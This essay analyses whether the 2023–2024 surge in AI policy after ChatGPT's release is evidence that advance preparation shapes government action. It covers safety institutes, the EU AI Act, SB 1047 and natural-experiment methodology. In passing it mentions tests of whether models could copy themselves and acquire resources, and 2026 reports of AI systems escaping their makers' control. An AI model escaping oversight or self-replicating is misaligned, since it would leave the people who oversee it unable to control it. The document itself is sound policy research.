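# Does the 2023 AI policy surge count as a natural experiment on advance preparation?

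## What happened in 2023 and 2024, and what remains of it

The 2023 surge is the rise in public and government attention to AI between the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the end of 2024. ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, could hold a conversation, draft an essay or write working code, and anyone could try it for free. Within months, governments that had mostly left AI to specialists began to pay attention to it. By the end of 2024 the United States had a presidential order on AI safety, the European Union had a law that covered the models behind products like ChatGPT, and Britain and the United States each had a public institute for testing such models.

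Before the surge, a fairly small community of researchers, donors and policy specialists had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years. During the surge, officials adopted some of the community's ideas and test methods and hired some of its members. Some people infer that early preparation works, because officials in a crisis have no time to invent things and use what already exists. Others reply that a product as startling as ChatGPT would have led governments to act anyway, with much the same results.

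Who is right matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for a later AI crisis. Preparation requires people to commit money and careers before anyone knows what the crisis will look like. If 2023 is good evidence that such work changes what governments do, a donor has a reason to pay for proposals and trained people that may go unused for ten years. If governments would have done the same things without it, the donor would do better to spend the money elsewhere or wait.

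### The terms of the argument

Groundwork means work on AI risk that people did before the surge and that they or others could use once it came. Proposals are the most familiar kind. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a paper urging governments to build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems, which somewhat resembles the work given to the institutes of 2023. Groundwork also includes test methods. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, set up a team to check whether language models could copy themselves and acquire resources. A third kind is trained staff, such as the people with technical knowledge whom the grantmaker Open Philanthropy sought to place in Washington policy jobs through a fellowship launched in 2021. Networks go back further, for instance to a 2017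 conference at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers and company leaders agreed on a list of principles. There were also standing organisations, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford in 2018. A resemblance between a piece of groundwork and a later policy does not establish that the groundwork led to the policy.

If nobody had done the groundwork, Britain might still have founded a testing institute in 2023, or it might have founded one a year later or created a different sort of body. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so any claim that the groundwork mattered rests on an estimate of it.

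A confounder influences both the groundwork and the outcome, so it can make one look like the cause of the other. The obvious candidate is progress in language models. The models of 2019 to 2022 drew researchers and donors into work on AI risk, and the same progress produced ChatGPT, which drew in governments. Groundwork and government action would then have risen together even if neither affected the other.

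A policy window, a term from the American political scientist John Kingdon, is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. After a bridge collapses, for example, a transport department may get the legislature to pass an inspection scheme drafted years earlier. If Kingdon's account is right, groundwork can matter a great deal, because it supplies the ready solution. But windows also close, and policies adopted during one may not last.

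Finally, the crunch period is the months or few years just before AI transforms the world, when decisions matter most and there is the least time to make them. For example, a government would be in a crunch period if it had six weeks to decide whether a company may deploy a model that can design its own successor. In practical terms, 2023 matters for whatever we can learn from it about that later period.

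### From ChatGPT to the California veto

People need to agree on what the outcomes of the surge were before they can argue about what caused them. The main events were as follows.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so.
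- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments, among them a promise to test their models for security risks before release.
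- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Developers of the largest models now had to report their training runs and safety-test results to the government, and federal agencies, as GZERO Media (2024) described it, had to begin writing rules and exploring uses of AI in their own work.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, the United States and China among them, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text on the risks of the most advanced models. That month Britain also set up its AI Safety Institute, the first such body with public backing according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The United States announced an institute of its own, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology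 (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.
- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force. It contains a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that can serve many different uses, with extra duties for the makers of the most powerful ones.
- 29 August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US institute test their new models before release. GZERO Media called this perhaps the Biden administration's biggest win on AI.
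- End of September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the most powerful models. It had passed both chambers of the legislature, and under it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers would have had to adopt comprehensive safety protocols and assess potential risks.

Governments were already working on AI policy before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 (*Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024), and the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, eight weeks before the release. Chinese ministries issued rules on AI-generated deepfakes on 25 November 2022, five days before it. In Europe, the surge added attention to general-purpose models within a law already in progress. The Commission's original draft had no rules for these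 models, and the EU institutions settled the final version of those rules only in December 2023.

The United States Congress passed almost no AI legislation. Gizmodo's *2024 showed it really is possible to rein in AI* said federal lawmakers "did very little" on legislation, although the House ended 2024 with a 273-page bipartisan report of principles and recommendations. Nearly everything the surge produced in Washington therefore rested on one president's decisions, and another president could undo it.

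### What happened to the results

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal what it called Biden's "dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation", as quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He soon signed a replacement that, according to IAPP's *The outlook for AI safety regulation in the US*, called for a new action plan within 180 days. The plan came out in July 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the administration's course since then as a consistent and deliberate turn to deregulation, aimed at beating China in AI.

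The US institute continued after the order ended. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained about "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, then listed tasks familiar from the 2023 debates. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By the autumn of 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

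One item on both lists is new compared with the Biden years. The centre must represent American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The EU's rules for general-purpose models could well fit that description. If so, the centre is now meant to guard against rules that came out of the same surge it did.

Britain changed less. In February 2025 the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, gave it a team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, added that security had been its focus from the start. Both men had an interest in presenting the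 change as continuity, but the later record fits their account fairly well. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a warning from the institute to a parliamentary committee, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* assigns the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Burnham hopes to turn such standards into an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

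The European rules took effect gradually, on the timetable set in the Act. Makers of general-purpose models have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties, including with fines, since August 2026. In California, Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative when he vetoed SB 1047. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. That month Trump signed an order intended to replace such state laws with a single national framework.

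In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, similar to the voluntary commitments of 2023. His administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

| Outcome of the surge | State in December 2024 | State in late 2026 |
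|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments to the White House | In effect, with no means of enforcement | A new voluntary pact covers similar ground, with no announced monitoring |
| Executive Order 14110 | In force, with agencies carrying it out | Gone since 20 January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding | Still non-binding; Britain seeks a G20 compact in 2027 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Running, with the new Labour government's support | AI Security Institute, with a narrower focus and more money |
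| US AI Safety Institute | Running, with an uncertain future | CAISSI, after two changes of name, with no permanent head |
| Testing of models before release, by agreement with the US institute | Two companies | Five companies, on renegotiated terms |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Law in force, duties not yet applicable | Duties apply; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
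| California's SB 1047 | Dead after the veto | Still dead; SB 53 in force in California, RAISE Act due to take effect in New York in January 2027 |

### The date of the score

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, drew up a tally on 3 December 2024 that looks much like the middle column. He found "outright failures and precarious achievements". SB 1047 had failed and left behind an organised opposition. Biden's order was in danger, which also threatened the reach of the US institute. Britain was the exception, since Labour seemed to be keeping most of the Conservatives' promises. The EU had passed its Act but had used up a lot of goodwill, and he doubted that Europe could make its rules count as its weight in AI declined. He concluded that the policy window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it".

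Though sceptical of much else, he singled out the safety institutes as the main success of the two years, because they had built up expertise with little political damage. Much of his complaint is that advocates should have put more of their effort into them.

Parts of this tally held up. The order was revoked within seven weeks, as Leicht had feared. By mid-February 2025, ten weeks after he wrote, there was reason to be gloomier than he had been, because the US institute's future was also uncertain and the British institute had dropped "safety" from its name. But as of late 2026, Europe has enforceable rules, California has a statute on frontier models, and the Prime Minister repeats the British institute's warnings to Parliament. Leicht had expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective the next time. SB 53 still became law, though it is much lighter, and a defender of his forecast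 could credit the opponents for that.

None of these dates is the correct one. Scoring in late 2026 draws on more information, but much has happened since 2024 that had nothing to do with anyone's groundwork from before 2022. The new British funding, for instance, followed a run of security incidents involving AI models in 2026. The longer one waits to score, the more the results reflect such later events. An early score leaves out laws with delayed start dates and gives too much weight to promises.

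### Adoption, binding force, budget, survival

The choice of measure moves the verdict at least as much as the date does.

Adoption is the most generous of these tests, because an idea passes if a government or company took it up at all. By that test, seven of the eight rows in the table were successes in December 2024 and still are, since a later repeal doesn't change the fact that Biden signed an order. People who cite 2023 as proof that preparation works usually seem to have adoption in mind, because their examples are events such as the founding of an institute or the signing of an agreement. Adoption is a fair measure of whether ideas can get through a policy window, but a poor measure of whether anybody became safer.

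In December 2024, the only rules from the surge that already bound developers of the largest models were the reporting duties in Biden's order, which was revoked weeks later. The EU had adopted duties for such models, but they did not yet apply. Leicht's judgement that the burst of advocacy had "failed to set up sufficiently binding and lasting measures so far" was accurate at the time. The groundwork has more binding force in late 2026, even without the order, because a company that ignores the European rules now risks a fine. The present rules may still be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, and the federal government wants to get rid of state laws like it.

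The US and British institutes began in the same month with much the same purpose, but their budgets differ widely. The US centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for its institute, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than ten times the US centre's yearly allocation, though it may cover several years. Someone judging the idea of a public testing institute by its funding would call it a clear success in Britain and a token effort in the United States.

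Survival is the hardest measure to apply, because it is unclear what has to survive. The American centre is the clearest example. Its name has changed twice, and in 2026 NIST also removed the word "safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and other organisations that works alongside it. The National reported that the consortium's goals now include AI innovation and adoption. Someone who sees the groundwork as a set of aims could reasonably say that it has not survived.

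The testing itself has grown, however. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it can examine before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and notes that developers often hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing" on updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). If the groundwork was the method of having government experts test models for dangerous abilities before public release, then it has survived the change to a hostile administration and reached more companies than it did under Biden.

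The institution around that method is in worse shape. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had lost one director within days of hiring him and the next within months. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the findings. ABC News also reported that the centre no longer publishes its research. That seems slightly too strong, since NIST lists a CAISSI publication on how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. But the complaint from members of Congress in August 2026 was about the centre's public reports on how safely particular systems perform, which guidance documents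 and a company's benchmark do not replace.

The centre also lacks a secure legal footing. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Committee approval is an early step, and one Commerce Secretary has already reshaped the centre by announcement, so another could presumably do the same.

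So the same body succeeds on adoption, has no power to compel anyone, scores badly on budget, and may or may not count as having survived, depending on what one hoped would survive. A person who picks the measure after seeing the results can reach nearly any verdict. It is safer to choose the measure based on the claim being tested. If the claim is that prepared ideas get adopted during a policy window, the right measure is adoption by the end of 2024. If the claim is that work done now will leave a government able to act in a crunch period, the right measure is working capacity some years later, and there the British institute is much better evidence than the American one.

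In his essay, Leicht also doubted that the advocacy had much improved the chances of comprehensive safety legislation by, say, 2028, because AI would probably cause medium-sized harms along the way that would have raised the alarm anyway. No version of the table can settle this, because doing so would require knowing what would have happened without the advocacy. An outcome can score full marks on all four measures even if the people who prepared for it made no difference to it. Their work may also have brought SB 1047 closer to passing, even though the bill failed.

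## Does the surge meet the conditions of a natural experiment?

The best way to find out whether groundwork changed what governments did would be to watch the same governments go through 2023 twice, once with the groundwork and once without it. The next best way is to compare governments that were alike in every way that matters except for the groundwork. People who call 2023 a natural experiment are claiming, in effect, that such a set of governments arose on its own. The researchers who developed the method have fairly strict views on when that happens.

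### Lotteries, earthquakes and city districts

In the strictest sense, a natural experiment requires a real lottery run by someone other than the researcher. Titiunik's *Natural Experiments* (2020) gives the example of Texas, where state senators drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide who would serve two-year terms and who would serve four-year terms. Most researchers use the term more loosely, for cases where some outside event other than a lottery decides who gets the treatment and the researcher argues that the assignment is "as if" random. Thad Dunning's *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences* (2012) proposes judging such a study by how plausible the claim of as-if randomness is, how credible the statistical model is, and how relevant the intervention is.

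Titiunik thinks the phrase "as if random" combines two conditions that need separate arguments. Let Y(1) be what a country would have done in 2023 and 2024 with groundwork behind it, Y(0) what it would have done without, and p the probability that it ended up with groundwork. The effect of groundwork in that country is Y(1) − Y(0), and one of the two terms is always a counterfactual. Chance played some part if 0 < p < 1 for every country, meaning each could have gone either way. A fair comparison also requires p to be unrelated to Y(1) and Y(0), at least after we allow for the differences between countries that we can see. Otherwise the prepared countries may be the ones that would have acted in any case.

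Earthquakes meet the requirement of chance because no family controls where the ground shakes. They fail the other requirement because huts collapse more often than concrete buildings, and people who live in huts differ from people who live in concrete buildings.

Titiunik's own definition therefore requires that the researcher neither designs the assignment of the treatment nor knows the probabilities behind it, and that an external event the units cannot directly control introduces chance. Even then, the researcher still has to argue that the groups are comparable. In one of her examples, Copenhagen gave four of its fifteen districts their own local administrations in 1996, and another researcher, Lassen, later compared turnout across the districts in a referendum on the scheme. City officials, rather than the districts themselves, chose the four to be representative of the city and recorded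 how they did it. Anyone can look up what the districts were like beforehand and adjust for the traits that the officials used.

### The shock and the treatment

In the argument about preparation, the treatment is the groundwork, and ChatGPT's release is the shock that gave the groundwork a chance to matter. The release looks useful to a researcher because it was sudden, has an exact date, and was not chosen by any government. But a shock that is close to random doesn't mean the groundwork was laid at random, just as a storm striking a coast more or less at random doesn't mean the towns there got their flood walls at random.

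The shock also reached practically every government within the same few months, so there is no group of unaffected countries to compare with. Researchers can still compare governments before and after November 2022, or compare AI with a technology that had no sudden burst of attention, such as quantum computing. Both comparisons support the claim that attention leads governments to act, but neither shows whether a government with ten years of groundwork did better than one with none.

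### Where people did the groundwork

Groundwork on AI risk was concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge, London, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area. People chose these places because they could find sympathetic academics, AI companies, donors and officials willing to meet them there. In Washington, the groundwork and the official interest came partly from the same person. Jason Matheny co-chaired the task force that wrote the federal government's AI research strategy in 2016 and then founded CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

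The British case is harder to interpret. The National AI Strategy of September 2021 already said that the government took the long-term risk from unaligned general AI seriously. This may mean that British officials were receptive and would have acted in 2023 whatever anyone had prepared. But researchers in Oxford and Cambridge had been talking to officials for years by then, so the passage could equally be an early result of that work. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

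The British example has no clear "before", because the groundwork there built up gradually from about 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Official receptiveness in any later year may be both an effect of earlier groundwork and a cause of more. Titiunik describes the same problem in a well-known study of whether people with more money, free time and civic skills take more part in politics. The study measured civic skills partly with a vocabulary test, but children begin to acquire vocabulary in infancy. So, unlike with Copenhagen's districts, there is no earlier period in which to check that the skilled and the unskilled were otherwise alike.

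Before the surge, no one scored countries on their groundwork. Some rankings covered governments' readiness for AI, such as the one by the consultancy Oxford Insights, but they mostly measured readiness to use AI in public services. Someone could build a score now from dated papers, grants and appointments, but they would already know that Britain founded a testing institute and would look for the British work that led to it. I doubt they would search Italian or Korean records as hard.

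Once a researcher has reason to think that every unit could have been either treated or untreated, Titiunik's next step is to compare the two groups on relevant pre-treatment traits. Here those would include the size of the AI industry, the habit of regulating technology, national wealth and the competence of the civil service. Britain and the United States would differ from most less-prepared countries on nearly all of these.

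### Who saw it coming

If people prepare because they can see a shock coming, the preparation is partly a response to the shock. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in 2023 that he had cut back his technical research during 2022 to work on outreach because he expected a surge of interest in AI. He thought language models would soon pass a certain score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam he had helped create, and that Google would then see AI as a threat to its search business. At a party some time before ChatGPT's release, he had also noticed well-connected people growing anxious about AI. He held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4.

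If he remembers his reasons correctly, part of the groundwork of 2022 was a response to signs that a surge was coming, rather than preparation made without such signs. The statement on extinction risk that his organisation published in May 2023 was among the most visible events of the surge. Its success may show that outreach prepared in advance works, but it may also show that someone who read the mood of influential people well enough to see the surge coming would have got their signatures without preparing in advance.

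Hendrycks seems to have been unusual. Another researcher, who works at an AI company, had expected the subject to go mainstream eventually but was surprised by how suddenly it happened. He wrote afterwards that with more warning he would have wanted bigger requests ready for governments. Most of the groundwork described earlier, from the Asilomar conference of 2017 to Whittlestone and Clark's paper of 2021, came too early to be a response to ChatGPT in particular. A careful analyst could leave out everything that began in 2022, but that would also remove the Alignment Research Center's testing team, one of the better candidates for groundwork that governments later used.

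### Shared advisers and copied texts

Comparisons between treated and untreated units normally assume that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. If I am unvaccinated but my neighbour's vaccination protects me, comparing the two of us understates the vaccine's effect.

In 2023 the governments often influenced one another. Britain invited other governments to Bletchley Park, and countries that had done hardly any groundwork of their own signed the same declaration as the host. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations for training a model, and California's SB 1047 used the same number. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, sat on the advisory board of the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American institute. His earlier work is therefore hard to assign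 to either side of a comparison between Britain and the United States.

If unprepared governments borrow from prepared ones in this way, the gap between them shrinks, and comparing countries tends to understate how much the groundwork helped. A small difference between countries is therefore weak evidence against preparation, but a large one isn't clean evidence for it either. The groundwork that helped Britain may have been done in California, so the country may be the wrong unit to compare.

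### OpenAI's ties to people worried about AI

The release of ChatGPT was not independent of the groundwork either. OpenAI's founders gave the dangers of advanced AI as one reason for starting it in 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that later paid for the Washington fellowship, awarded OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Before Christiano founded his own centre, he worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. He and his colleagues saw this as safety research, and OpenAI then used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

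So some of the people who prepared for the shock also helped to cause it. If nobody had worried about AI risk, Christiano's tests and the Washington fellows would not have existed, but ChatGPT might not have come out in November 2022 either. Google and others had strong language models by then, and I would guess that some company would have released a popular chatbot within a year or two. The safety community therefore probably affected when the shock came more than whether it came. Still, asking what governments would have done about ChatGPT without the groundwork means holding fixed an event that the same community helped to cause.

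Under Titiunik's definition, the event has to be external only to the units that receive the treatment. ChatGPT's release qualifies if the units are governments, since no government had any say in it, but not if they are organisations working on AI risk.

### Preparedness in 183 countries and 3,141 counties

Researchers in public health and disaster policy have studied whether preparation is worthwhile, using far better data than anyone has for 2023, and their findings are still open to dispute.

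The Global Health Security Index scores countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. Its first edition appeared in 2019, just before COVID-19. The pandemic resembles the 2023 surge in that one shock hit nearly everyone, and countries entered it with different amounts of preparation. In early results, countries with higher scores seemed to do no better than those with lower scores, or even worse.

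Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, traced this to two distortions. One was under-reporting. A country with good laboratories and death records finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so preparation makes its recorded toll look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* supports this. The index had no relationship with reported cases 100 days after a country's first case, but after correction for incomplete data, a 10% higher score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections. The other was age, since richer and better-prepared countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed mostly older people.

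To deal with both, Ledesma and colleagues took estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, in 183 countries for 2020 and 2021. They then computed a ratio for each country:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate in each age group × the country's population in that age group)

A ratio above 1 means that more people died than American death rates would imply for a population of that age. The correlation between the index and excess mortality was close to zero (0.11) before the age correction and −0.39 after it. With income per head held constant, the ratio was 0.21 lower for each additional 5 points on the index (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 0.06 to 0.37).

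I would not rely heavily on this result. The relationship disappeared when the researchers replaced their excess-death estimates, which came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They sensibly prefer the institute's figures because these depend less on reported deaths. But almost half the world's countries lack the data to track excess deaths, according to *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, and these countries are not a random subset. Whether the relationship appears therefore depends on which statistical model is used to estimate excess deaths where data are missing.

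The age correction may also matter less where data are good. In *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, Madden (2026) found that it hardly changed the ranking of a selection of countries, with rank correlations above 0.95. I suspect the correction matters most for poor countries with young populations, where death records are weakest. There may also be a conflict of interest, since the GHS Index website lists the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's publishers, among the authors' employers.

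The index's "risk environment" category, which covers a country's political and social condition more than its outbreak plans, had the strongest correlations. Government effectiveness alone had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, against −0.27 for emergency planning and −0.12 for practising those plans. Risk environment was also the only category whose relationship with mortality held under the other two sets of death estimates. The United States had the highest overall score of any country but only the 41st lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. For AI, this suggests that Britain may have built a testing institute quickly because its government is good at building new public bodies, and that the groundwork gets too much credit.

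Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, had better data, which covered federal disaster spending and disaster damage in the 3,141 US counties for the elections from 1988 to 2004. Preparedness spending included flood control, grants to reduce hazards and contingency planning. They related the damage in each election cycle to preparedness spending in the previous two cycles. Their model compared each county with itself over time, so a county's permanent geography could not produce the result. It also removed changes common to the whole country in a given year.

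Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending reduced later damage by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49.4 million, while the extra spending was only $6.7 million. Each dollar spent therefore saved a little over $7 within one cycle. They put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and a 6% yearly loss of effectiveness.

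Storms and floods strike different counties in different years, so this study covers many shocks, while the pandemic and the surge are one shock each. Healy and Malhotra also looked at how the government had allocated the money. Relief spending rose with damage and favoured counties that had supported the president's party. Preparedness spending was not significantly related to either, which makes those two explanations of the result less likely. Other explanations remain. An energetic county official might win preparedness grants and also enforce the building code. Counties that have just had a disaster also tend to get more preparedness money, and their next few years would usually be calmer anyway. When they controlled for earlier damage and relief, Healy and Malhotra's estimate fell from 0.134% to 0.106%.

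They also considered spillover, since a project in one county can protect the next. When they added spending in the five nearest counties to their analysis of votes, the results barely changed, but this check did not cover damage.

Their average also includes spending meant to improve the response to a disaster, such as training for emergency workers. That spending had no significant effect of its own on damage, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. Most AI groundwork consisted of plans, methods and trained people, so it resembles that training more than a flood wall, and one should not apply the $15 figure to it.

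Healy and Malhotra mainly studied voters, who rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparation. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes this, drawing on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. If Healy and Malhotra are right about the incentives, though, governments will tend to leave preparation to others. For AI risk, preparation fell largely to private donors, who chose where to spend.

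| | COVID-19 (Ledesma and colleagues) | US disasters (Healy and Malhotra) | The 2023 surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 183 countries | 3,141 counties over several election cycles | A handful of governments |
| Shocks | One, nearly everywhere at once | Many, in different places and years | One, nearly everywhere at once |
| Measure of preparation | Index score; the 2019 and 2021 editions gave nearly identical results | Federal spending records | None from before the surge |
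| Outcome | Excess deaths, adjusted for age | Damage in dollars | Disputed |
| Who decided where to prepare | Mostly the countries themselves | Mostly federal agencies | Donors, researchers and some officials |

The pandemic research also shows that preparation can distort measures of outcomes. For a while, well-prepared countries looked worse because preparation had improved their counting. With AI, prepared countries could instead look better than they should. People from the AI risk community tend to measure success by safety institutes and tests for dangerous abilities, which are what the community prepared. A country that responded to ChatGPT in some other way, as China did in 2023 with rules for public chatbots, scores low on these measures however much it did.

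### The most generous reading, and the label

The case for calling 2023 a natural experiment on preparation is stronger than the failed conditions suggest. Chance determined where some of the groundwork was done. Bostrom could have founded his institute in another country, and his choice of university presumably had nothing to do with how British ministers would react to ChatGPT eighteen years later. If such early accidents explain much of why Britain had more groundwork than, say, France, then chance played a part in the assignment. Most of the work was also finished too early to have been timed to ChatGPT's release, which governments did not control.

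A defender could also compare issues within one government instead of comparing countries, which would hold national wealth and the quality of the civil service constant. In 2023 the British government faced worries about dangerous models and about AI companies' use of copyrighted work. Early tests for dangerous abilities already existed, as did people who could run them, and Britain had an institute within the year. There was no agreed proposal on copyright, and in early 2024 the government gave up on getting AI companies and copyright holders to accept a voluntary code.

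I think this is the best version of the argument, but it still has a flaw. Two organised industries were fighting each other over copyright, while hardly anyone was lobbying against a testing institute. People who prepare proposals also tend to choose issues where they expect to make progress. An easy issue would then attract both preparation and government action, which is the confounding that the comparison was meant to avoid.

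The 2023 surge is therefore a natural experiment only in the loose sense, and only on how sudden attention affects governments. It had a sharp date and an event outside governments' control caused it, but there were no untouched countries to compare against. On the effect of advance preparation, it is a comparative case study with few cases, and those cases kept influencing each other.

This matters less than it may seem, because Titiunik herself says that a bad natural experiment can be worse than a careful study without one. But it does change which evidence should persuade us. The fact that Britain had more groundwork than Italy and founded an institute sooner should count for rather little. A dated draft that reappears almost word for word in a government document, or an official's note from the time explaining why the government chose one design over another, should count for much more.

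## Estimating what would have happened without the groundwork

People were arguing about what would have happened without the groundwork before the surge was a year old. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI, posted *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk discuss it. He argued that substantial regulation was coming whatever that community did. Several readers replied that he had overlooked the years of work behind the events he described.

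### Barnett and his critics

Barnett was criticizing what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, had argued in 2017 that no event would ever make it common knowledge that the time to act had come. In 2022 the researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined someone using AI to make a virus that killed about 1,000 people, and the public forgetting it as quickly as it forgets an oil spill.

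Against this, Barnett listed events that had happened while AI was still fairly harmless: Biden's order, the British summit, a congressional hearing, the press coverage, the statement on extinction risk and the letter calling for a pause. He thought the timing showed that progress in language models was the main cause, "rather than any special push from EAs" (effective altruists). In the comments, he added that he expected governments to "generally regulate a new scary technology that comes out by default".

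One reader answered that these measures "did not 'just happen'" and that much of the effort behind them had come from people in AI safety. Another commenter, Siebe Rozendal, suggested that earlier work had made the arguments respectable, so eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio could read up on them and speak openly. Ulrik Horn pointed to a ranking of AI think tanks that placed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute above Chatham House, the old London foreign-policy institute. Rozendal agreed with Horn's conclusion but advised against relying on the ranking. It was based on a survey of thousands of think tanks, journalists, donors and policymakers, and some rather obscure institutes came out near the top.

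Barnett's timing argument is weaker than it looks. Hardly anyone disputes that ChatGPT set off the surge, but we can't tell from the date of a government's response whether somebody had already prepared the plan. He also counts the pause letter and the extinction statement as society's spontaneous reaction, although his own community organised both, through organisations that existed to work on such risks.

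Rozendal's critics had little evidence either. His account is plausible, but Hinton said in 2023 that recent language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people, and Hinton could have found the old arguments on his own.

The community's surprise is also a poor guide to whether its groundwork mattered. One commenter, SammyDMartin, wrote that events had gone about as well as the 98th percentile of some people's expectations, but only about the 60th percentile of his own. Another, JWS, attributed the earlier pessimism partly to a libertarian streak among Bay Area technologists, who expected little of any government. People who underestimate governments will be surprised when governments act, whether or not their own work made the difference.

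### Causing, shaping and hastening

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Barnett mostly wanted to know which problems would get solved without further work by the AI risk community. That question concerns the value of the next year's effort, given the groundwork already done. One of his reasons for optimism was that people often rely on well-informed experts. But in 2023 many of the experts on dangerous AI had gained their expertise by doing the groundwork. His default scenario therefore includes some effects of the groundwork, which an estimate of what would have happened without it must exclude.

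The claim that groundwork mattered can mean three things. Groundwork may have led governments to act when they otherwise would not have, changed which rules they passed, or led them to pass the same rules sooner. The same piece of evidence can support one of these claims and count against another.

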